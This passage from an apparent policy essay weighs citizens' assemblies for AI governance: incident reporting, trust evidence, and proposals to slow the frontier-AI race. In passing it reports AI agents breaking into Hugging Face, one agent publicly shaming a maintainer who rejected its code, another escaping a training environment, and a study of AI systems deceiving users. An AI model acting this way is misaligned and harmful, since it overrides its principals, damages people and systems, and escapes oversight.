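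Diagnosis is different because it requires people who can read an agent's records and work quickly. Variety may still help, but the group should be drawn from people who can do the job. Hong and Page illustrate their argument with job applicants who all score at least 60 percent on a test of ability. For the break-in, this suggests combining a network engineer, someone who trains models and an outside investigator, rather than adding 40 residents. An unfamiliar failure may be highly unpredictable, but people without technical training would still lack the skills to investigate it.

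An assembly that deliberates over several weekends is too slow to respond to an emergency, but it could decide in advance what officials may do. For example, it might let them suspend a model for 72 hours if the model breaks into outside systems, provided that they publish their reasons within a week and get approval for any extension. Officials could then act within minutes under rules the public had helped write. However, the assembly would have to foresee the emergency, because a rule that covers only break-ins won't help when a model starts giving dangerous medical advice.

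A later review can check whether officials kept to those bounds, and its members have time to hear from everyone involved. But they will also know the outcome, which may make a reckless decision look wise because nobody was hurt. Organisers could reduce this problem by first showing members only what officials knew when they acted.

### Expertise, secrecy, speed and manipulation

Even for the tasks that suit them, assemblies face the objection that their members don't understand AI. Landemore usually answers that members can learn from experts without deferring to them. Democracy Journal describes expertise in her assemblies as "on tap" rather than "on top". In France, she helped guide an assembly of 185 citizens on end-of-life care, which also involves technical knowledge and hard moral choices. Her answer is a good one if the experts disagree in front of the members. If the experts all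 come from one company or share a mistaken assumption, the members are in the same position as the 101 voters who received the misleading briefing. Members should therefore be able to call their own witnesses, which those in Snohomish County wanted to do but couldn't.

Secrecy is a problem because some facts about AI are dangerous to share, such as how a model helped someone modify a virus or which software flaws nobody has fixed. But an assembly that sets acceptable risk needs to know only how likely and how serious an attack would be, not how to carry one out. Reviewing a company requires more detail, and the company has a reason to call embarrassing facts dangerous. An independent inspector who could see everything and answer the members' questions would make it harder for the company to hide those facts, although members would have to trust the inspector.

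Landemore answers the objection that deliberation is too slow by proposing a consultation in three stages. AI models would first question huge numbers of people online and produce an interim draft within months. People would then discuss it with each other online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could amend or replace the earlier results. This would give the public some influence early on, even if AI develops too fast for the later stages. It would still be far too slow for an emergency, so it works better for setting limits beforehand than for responding.

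The risk of manipulation is the hardest objection to answer fully. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the hope that small deliberative groups can remove power from democracy. A company with billions at stake will try to influence whichever group decides. Choosing members by lot makes it hard to bribe or lobby them before the draw, and secret voting makes it hard to check whether a bribe worked. But the company can still influence the briefing, the choice of witnesses and the news members read at home.

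The voting rule also affects how many people a company has to win over. Under Snohomish County's 80 percent threshold, six of 29 members could block a recommendation, compared with 15 under simple majority rule. A high threshold therefore makes it harder for a company to push a proposal through but easier to stop a new restriction. Organisers who expect heavy lobbying against restrictions should probably choose a lower threshold, and publish the briefing and witness list early enough for critics to object before the vote.

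## Does public participation make a society more resilient to AI?

An assembly can write sensible rules for an emergency, but they help only if somebody notices the emergency and people follow the rules. Suppose a bank's AI assistant starts sending some customers' savings to fraudsters. Public participation might make society more resilient to this in four ways:

- *Reporting.* Customers notice the missing money before the developer does and tell someone who can act.
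- *Compliance.* The bank asks customers to confirm large payments by phone, and more of them do so because members of the public helped to choose the rule.
- *Repeated review.* A public panel meets every few months, finds that deaf customers can't use the phone check, and gets the bank to change it.
- *Dispersed control.* No single manager or official can remove the safeguards, so one bad decision doesn't expose everybody.

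### Do people report harms that developers miss?

Developers do overlook some harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compared the risks that developers described for their models on Hugging Face with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers build from news reports. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of these cases, but developers seldom mentioned them. So outsiders know about harms that developers leave out, although much of this knowledge came from journalists.

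*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct data, from failures at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the failures in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. But these people included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. Nearly half of the AI services were also still in development or preview, so the share reported by people may have fallen as monitoring improved. Customers' reports probably matter most when a model gives bad answers, because a monitor can easily detect a stopped server but may miss a fluent but wrong answer.

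People also publicise failures without any official scheme. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system seemed to deceive its user or act against the user's wishes. With help from AI models, they identified 698 separate incidents among 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. In the most serious one, an AI agent published a blog post shaming the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its proposed change to a widely used program. Databases that rely on news reports contain few incidents of this kind.

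About three quarters of the 698 incidents got the lowest score that still counted as credible, and some screenshots may be fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report reactions to medicines. Officials can't verify every report, but they can still learn from patterns across them. A bigger problem is that people who post about AI agents on X are not typical of the public.

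Even if somebody complains about a harm, it may not get into an AI incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages it must pass through. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it, and a database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. In an invented example, harms to well-connected English speakers have an 80 percent chance of getting through each stage, and harms to other people have a 60 percent chance. About 26 percent of the first group's harms would reach the database (0.8⁶), compared with about 5 percent of the second group's (0.6⁶). The first group would appear to suffer more than five times as much harm even if both suffered equally.

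*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that AI incident databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A county could reduce this bias by taking reports by phone and in several languages. However, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found little work on how to help people without technical knowledge report an incident (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

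Reports sent to a company may also never reach anyone else. An OpenAI user can attach a conversation's identification number to a complaint, which lets the company look up what happened. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse reports that stay inside the company. They therefore can't tell whether the company is ignoring a pattern.

### Trust and compliance in the pandemic

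No study seems to have examined whether people comply better with AI safeguards that the public helped to choose. The usual argument is that participation raises trust, and that people who trust the authorities and one another are more willing to follow advice. A good deal of evidence from COVID-19 supports the second claim.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted each country's estimated infection rate for things governments can't easily change, such as the seasons, altitude and population density. They then tested the adjusted rates against measures of preparedness, health care, government and trust, one at a time.

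Countries where more people trusted the government had fewer infections, as did countries where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted". Bollyky and colleagues estimated the effect of raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust, assuming the relationship was causal. Higher trust in government might have prevented 12.9 percent of the world's infections (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8 percent), and higher trust between people 40.3 percent (24.3 to 51.4).

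This is weaker support for public participation than it looks. The larger figure is for trust between people, but a government that consults the public mainly hopes to increase trust in itself. The study found no significant association between infections and how democratic a country's elections were, and it did not measure citizens' assemblies. The evidence on compliance is also mixed. Countries with more trust had higher vaccination rates, at least among the richer countries that could get vaccines. The study also reports that people reduced their movements more in countries with less corruption, but it does not report such a link for trust.

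The study can't show that trust was the cause. It compares national averages, and countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption, which may be the actual causes. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found that higher social trust went with lower mortality within one country too, but this is still a correlation.

AI also differs from a virus because it can be used to exploit trust, which weakens the analogy. A fraudster with a cloned voice, for example, relies on people's trust in their relatives, their bank or the police. A society that trusted every official-sounding message would be less resilient to such fraud, so people need to check who sent a warning and still trust the genuine ones.

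### Social ties after a tsunami

Research on natural disasters suggests that taking part in community life can help people recover. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, older residents of Ofunato set up a community café called Ibasho. *Social capital building interventions and self-reported post-disaster recovery in Ofunato, Japan* (Lee, Aldrich and colleagues, 2022) analysed a survey of more than 1,100 residents from autumn 2014, about a year after the café opened. Residents rated how far their families had recovered on a scale from 0 to 4. The 114 who had visited the café averaged 2.81, and the others averaged 2.57.

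After the researchers adjusted for age, education, trust and other social ties, each step up in how often people visited, such as from once a month to a few times a month, was associated with about 18 percent higher odds of reporting better recovery. Two methods of making visitors and non-visitors more comparable gave estimates of 25 and 18 percent.

These methods can't correct for unmeasured differences. Cheerful people may be more likely both to visit a café and to say that things are going well, and people whose families had recovered may have had more time to visit. The survey also recorded only residents' own accounts of their recovery, at one point in time. One of the study's five authors belonged to the Ibasho organisation. Even if the café helped, it gave people friends and activities rather than a say in the city's decisions. Forty strangers who meet for a few weekends to discuss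 AI would probably form fewer lasting ties than the café's visitors did.

Social ties may even be dangerous in the first hours of a disaster. *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* followed 860 older people on the coast. The tsunami killed 33 of them. Those with more social connections were more likely to die that day, perhaps because they stopped to check on others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Over the next 38 months, survivors with frequent social contact died at less than half the rate of other survivors.

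### Does an assembly raise trust among people outside it?

Most people will never sit in a citizens' assembly, so any effect on national resilience has to come through people who only hear about one. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) tested the effect of hearing about such a body on 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Participants read invented newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without them.

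The table shows how hearing about the assembly changed people's answers, on scales from 1 to 7, compared with hearing about a decision that the government discussed only internally.

| Measure | Government adopted both recommendations | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| General trust in the government | No clear change | −0.24 |
| Trust in its transport decisions | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
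| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |

Asking for advice and ignoring it was therefore worse than not asking. Adopting one of the two recommendations also seemed to lower support, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, but the researchers had not predicted this and treat it cautiously.

Governments often follow only part of the advice they get. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite a review of 55 assemblies and similar bodies, in which governments carried out all of the recommendations in about 40 percent of cases, some of them in 50 percent and none in 10 percent. If the experiment's effects on trust in transport decisions applied to these cases, with a drop of 0.15 for partial adoption, the average effect would be about zero (0.4 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.26 ≈ −0.02). This rough calculation suggests that holding more assemblies won't raise trust by itself. OpenAI adopted some of the changes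 its 2025 consultation suggested and rejected or postponed others, so it could have lost trust among people who heard about the consultation.

The sample over-represented men, older people and graduates, and it is easier to say you accept a transport decision than to obey an inconvenient rule. But an Irish experiment supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) found that assemblies made decisions seem more legitimate mainly when the authorities honoured the recommendations. The gain in perceived legitimacy came from people with low political trust, whom officials most need to reach in a crisis.

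In *Can local mini-publics invigorate democracy?*, Ziaja and May surveyed a rural German municipality before and after an assembly of 30 residents met in the winter of 2024–25 to discuss a run-down event hall. Compared with similar people elsewhere, residents across the municipality became more satisfied with democracy and less likely to see politics as "all talk, no action". But only 625 of about 10,500 adults answered both surveys, and they may have been unusually interested in local politics. The result may also not carry over to AI, because many residents would have known the hall, whereas few people have a comparable connection to an AI company's release policy.

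Evidence on trust in AI is less encouraging. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment from 2023 in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in government AI projects. Their existing views of government, AI and privacy mattered more. Similarly, hearing that an assembly has approved a safeguard may do little to reassure people who already distrust whoever runs it.

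### Can repeated review correct mistakes?

Public complaints can lead a company to correct its AI system. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an incident with a Replit coding agent that came to light on X and attracted so much attention that the company had to update the agent. Publicity worked in this case, but a less dramatic failure might have gone uncorrected.

A regular public review could follow up the less dramatic failures, provided that someone is required to act on its findings. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk. Someone also has to work out the cause and change the system. Even Microsoft, with full access to its own records, took about 70 percent longer to deal with failures in its generative AI services than in its other services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to human reports, which often went to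 the wrong team first.

Meta has held several public forums on AI, but each covered new questions, so they were not repeated checks on the same decision. A better test would bring a panel back every six months and show it its earlier recommendations, what the company did about each and what happened next. The test would also need to compare the results with those of a company whose staff reviewed the same decisions without a panel, because staff might have found the mistakes anyway.

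### Dispersing control and dispersing capability

Dispersed control can prevent one body's mistake from affecting everyone. Suppose three bodies must all agree before a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of agreeing by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly agree only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³).

Dispersing the capability has the opposite effect. If three companies can each publish such a model on their own, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). Gandhi and colleagues cite the view that dangerous capabilities may spread gradually rather than sit at a single point of failure, which would make it harder for regulators to monitor them and enforce rules. With more providers, services would keep running if one failed, but attackers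 would also have more models to choose from.

Shared control can also stop society from acting quickly when it needs to. If three bodies must approve an urgent software fix and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will block it. An organised interest makes this worse because it needs to win over only one of the three. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could use a seat on one body to block a rule requiring them to screen orders.

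Consulting the public takes time, even if the public has no veto. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that emergency responders may need information within hours or minutes, while the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. Waiting for a public meeting would add to the delay.

Openness can also help attackers. A user who posts the exact wording that defeated a chatbot's safeguards gives it to everyone else. A confidential reporting channel would reduce this danger, as long as somebody outside the company could check that the company had fixed the problem and then published the report.

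### Which links have evidence from AI?

Of the ways public participation could make a society more resilient to AI, only public reporting of failures has much direct evidence from AI. People notice failures that automatic monitors and news-based databases miss, but researchers have not shown that more public reporting reduces harm. The claim that participation improves compliance rests on an analogy with the pandemic and on experiments about other kinds of decisions. The benefits of repeated review and dispersed control are plausible but largely untested for AI.

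It would be fairly easy to test whether public participation makes people more likely to comply with safety measures. A bank could let a citizens' panel choose between two equally safe ways of confirming large payments, then introduce the chosen one for all its customers. It would tell a random half of them about the panel and compare how many in each half completed the check. If the rates were similar, the bank would have little reason to think that a panel's approval makes people more careful.

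## Could a citizens' assembly help to slow the race between AI developers?

A bank can protect its own customers, but it can't affect how quickly AI companies build more capable models. In September 2026, the heads of some of those companies began saying publicly that the companies should slow down. Two supporters of citizens' assemblies replied that the companies can't simply agree to do this, and that a worldwide assembly could help.

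### The proposals to pace frontier AI

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, which he calls pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

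Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would give researchers time to make them much safer. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
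2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same pledge about evaluators. On November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on the limits together, and each would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing the next limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be,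 who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects to basing a limit on perplexity because it describes a model after the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve science problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

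These proposals are vague about the public's role. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation, but his three steps involve only companies, evaluators and governments. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they ask the labs to agree on the limits. Kaplan's objections are about what to measure, not who should decide. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits. This would give voters an indirect say through Congress, although Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

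### The race as a stag hunt

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, think that agreement among chief executives would not end the race. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American labs and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if the United States slowed down. If the race between the countries ended, the companies would lose this excuse.

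People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, no matter what the other does. Landemore and Tang instead compare it to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Each would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. For AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can get by racing.

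The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference. It shows what a developer gains, depending on what it and its only rival do.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival will pace, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. The developer should therefore pace only if *p* is above 75 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 60 percent expects 2.4 from pacing, so it races. If its rival has the same doubts, both race and get 3, although both would prefer to pace together and get 4. At 80 percent, pacing is worth 3.2, so the developer paces.

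More rivals make this harder. If four rivals decide independently and the stag escapes when any of them races, each would have to be about 93 percent likely to pace for there to be a 75 percent chance that all four do (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75).

Landemore and Tang conclude that the developers need assurance rather than coercion. Assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are a first step towards verification. But a lab's rivals have little reason to trust evaluators whom the lab brought in and who judge it by its own limits. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

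### When assurance is not enough

The argument depends on the payoffs. Suppose racing against a rival who paces is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gets a lasting commercial or military advantage. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p* on average, which is always more than the 4*p* from pacing. Even a developer certain that its rival will pace gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a perfectly credible witness would not help, because a developer with proof that its rival was pacing would know that it could win by racing.

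A penalty could change this. Suppose a developer that races has a 50 percent chance of being caught and loses 2.5 if it is, an average loss of 1.25. Racing is then worth 3.75 against a rival that paces and 1.75 against one that races. The developer does better by pacing if it thinks the rival is more than 87.5 percent likely to pace. The game is a stag hunt again, so assurance matters, but the developer needs more assurance than before.

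Which game describes the real race depends largely on how dangerous people think the race is. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) cites the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a country and a lead is worth 6 if nothing goes wrong, but a country with the lead has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the country counts a catastrophe as 0, the lead is worth 5.4 on average, so it prefers to race. If it counts a catastrophe as −20, the lead is worth only 3.4, so it prefers the slowdown. Two governments that agree about the risk could therefore be in different games because they differ on how bad a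 catastrophe would be.

President Trump seems to value the lead highly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". However, Constantin reports that OpenAI, by its own account, temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models that month because an agent had got out of a training environment, and that this set it back against its competitors. A developer may thus slow down alone when the danger is obvious enough, but a pause after an incident is much easier to justify than a long slowdown before one.

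### A global consultation in three tiers

In August, before the chief executives called for a slower pace, Landemore published a plan to ask people all over the world what AI is for. The resulting "global constitution" could give an assembly or a government a standard for judging the pace of AI development, though the plan would not set that pace directly.

If there were a few years to spare, she would start with in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible. Because there may not be, she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds:

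1. Within months, the companies' chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people or more what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into an interim draft, with separate results by region where people's preferences differ.
2. People would then deliberate with each other online, in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They would test the draft and replace some of its recommendations.
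3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed their results into a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The companies come first because of their reach. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, Meta has reported about the same number for Meta AI, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. Landemore notes that no government, broadcaster or international body has ever been in two-way contact with so many people at once.

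Landemore concedes that the first tier's draft would have limited legitimacy, because the people who reply may not be representative. If 1 percent of a billion users replied, the companies would have 10 million answers, which would give them a precise picture of the kind of person who replies but no information about people who don't use chatbots. The AI models that summarise the answers also tend to reflect a narrower range of values than the public holds. Landemore relies on the later tiers to correct the first, but this works less well for decisions about pace. If a company relied on the interim draft to release a dangerous model, it could not take back the weights if a later assembly disagreed.

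An earlier version of the idea gave the companies a smaller role. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, wanted the United Nations to commission a global assembly to set the boundaries of AI and draft a universal bill of rights, after which local assemblies would write specific policies. They left open who would run the process, but wanted former members of citizens' assemblies to help govern it, with a balance between richer and poorer countries. In the 2026 plan, the companies start the process and the UN convenes only the final assembly, which makes the process faster but less independent.

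### Can it happen fast enough?

Organising a global assembly has been slow so far. After the 2023 article, Landemore wrote in early 2024 about plans to launch a permanent one at a UN summit that September. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson said it was still being set up, with an initial focus on climate. If Amodei is right that a group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage within a year, an assembly that takes this long to organise would come too late.

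Supporters reply that Landemore's first tier would produce something within months, and the slower tiers would take over if time allowed. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* also argues that panels chosen by lot can reconvene quickly, and that parallel juries could each take one part of the subject, such as safety or economic change. Quick reconvening is plausible once the members have been recruited and briefed, but the first meeting would still take a long time to arrange.

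The plans are also somewhat circular, because Amodei expects a slower pace to give the public time to deliberate, while Landemore and Tang want public deliberation to make a slower pace possible. A short voluntary slowdown by the leading labs might get both started. A standing assembly could then agree in advance on what should trigger a further slowdown, so that nobody would have to wait for it to meet.

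### Would people choose to slow down?

Most Americans seem to want a slower pace. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, although each poll worded the question differently. People elsewhere may disagree. Landemore expects Western participants to focus more on caution, and participants in Africa and India to focus more on economic development. A global assembly could decide that the race should continue, or that poorer countries should catch up before anyone slows down.

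An assembly could also distinguish between kinds of AI. In a Japanese television interview, summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants safe uses such as translation to keep accelerating, and wants computing power to go to them instead of to systems far beyond people's understanding. People who benefit from translation or medical research might find this easier to accept than a general slowdown. However, the distinction is hard to apply because the same large model may be able to both translate and hack.

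### Penalties that only governments can impose

Landemore does not expect her global constitution to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She acknowledges that many of its signatories violate it every day. If her constitution also took decades to gain force, it would do little to slow a race between AI developers that might be decided in a few years.

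She also expects countries and companies that refuse to take part to face penalties. They could be left out of joint safety research, lose preferential access to chips and computing power, and lose diplomatic credibility. In the game above, large enough penalties could turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. But governments, not an assembly, would have to impose them. The threat is weak against the United States, which has more control over the supply of advanced chips than any other country. It may also be weak against China, which already faces American export controls that Amodei wants to keep. Offering China more chips in return for verified pacing would be a stronger incentive, but it would reduce the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

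Tang's own example suggests that assurance must be backed by rules. Tang compares voluntary pledges by AI companies to the period before the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and says companies switched refrigerants only once the treaty set an end date. The protocol also penalised countries that did not join by restricting trade with them.

### Washington and Beijing

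A citizens' assembly that acts as a witness between the United States and China can't reassure a side that doesn't believe it. If a global assembly of 100 people matched the world's population, about 17 members would be Chinese and four would be American. The American government might object to having so few members, since many of the leading labs are in the United States. The Chinese government could object to an assembly it had no part in selecting, but if it controlled the selection, Americans would doubt the result. Members from either country might also find it risky to contradict their own government.

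Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a looser design, in which local dialogues follow a common framework and contribute to one global report. The Citizens' Track on AI wants something similar from its community assemblies. China and the United States could then each hold their own assembly. This would make participation easier, but each country would have to trust the other's organisers, which is the problem the assembly was supposed to solve.

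Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. However, both governments could use a hotline without accepting anyone else's judgement, and it would not commit either of them to slowing AI development.

### Keeping the companies from controlling the result

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A limit that kept every company in its current position would suit Anthropic, so somebody else should design it, though this does not show that Amodei is insincere. Austin similarly argues that any system for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable.

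Landemore's first tier does not meet this standard well. The companies would supply the chatbots, hold the answers and run the models that write the draft. They could influence the result without falsifying any replies, by asking "What should AI do for you?" more prominently than "Should we stop?" Landemore suggests having models from several companies debate the answers, but admits that a small number of labs would still control those models. Her main safeguard is the UN, which she wants to guarantee that technology companies do not end up owning a process they started. The UN could do this better if it approved the questions beforehand and gave outside researchers access to the answers.

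Landemore and Tang's assembly would be independent of the labs from the start, so it would be better suited to decisions about the pace of AI development. It would still need money, and a company that funded it could threaten to withdraw that funding. Governments could reduce this risk by collecting a fixed contribution from every frontier developer.

### What an assembly could verify

Members of an assembly could not discover a secret training run themselves, but they might make other people's findings more believable.

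Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is pacing, and that evaluators would find and report 70 percent of secret training runs. In 100 such cases, the rival would be pacing in 60 and racing in 40, and the evaluators would miss 12 of those 40. If they report nothing wrong, the developer can put the chance that its rival is pacing at 60 out of 72, or about 83 percent, which is enough for it to pace in the original stag hunt. But if it suspects that evaluators hired by the rival would report only 20 percent of secret runs, it would expect them to miss 32 of the 40. The chance is then 60 out of 92, or about 65 percent, and the developer races.

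An assembly could reduce this suspicion by choosing the evaluators, setting the limits they apply and publishing what they find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators could check these figures, and an assembly could then decide, for example, how much of the research AI may do without close human oversight. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* would also have assemblies review whether institutions acted legitimately, which could include whether a lab obstructed its evaluators.

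The assurance would depend on the labs choosing a good measure. If they agreed on a perplexity limit, an assembly could truthfully report that every lab was complying while they all raced ahead through reinforcement learning. The evaluators would also need access in both countries, but the promises so far come from American companies.

A specialised international body might be better than a citizens' assembly at checking compliance with agreed limits. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises leaving AI governance to a group of democracies and calls for a UN process on verification. It draws on arms control, where inspectors have had to work between rivals who distrust each other. It would give a body with broad international legitimacy the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them. Such a body could employ specialists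 to examine computing records, which an assembly of ordinary citizens could not do. An assembly could still choose the limits to be enforced and review the inspectors' conduct, which would help most if governments doubted the inspectors' independence more than their skill.
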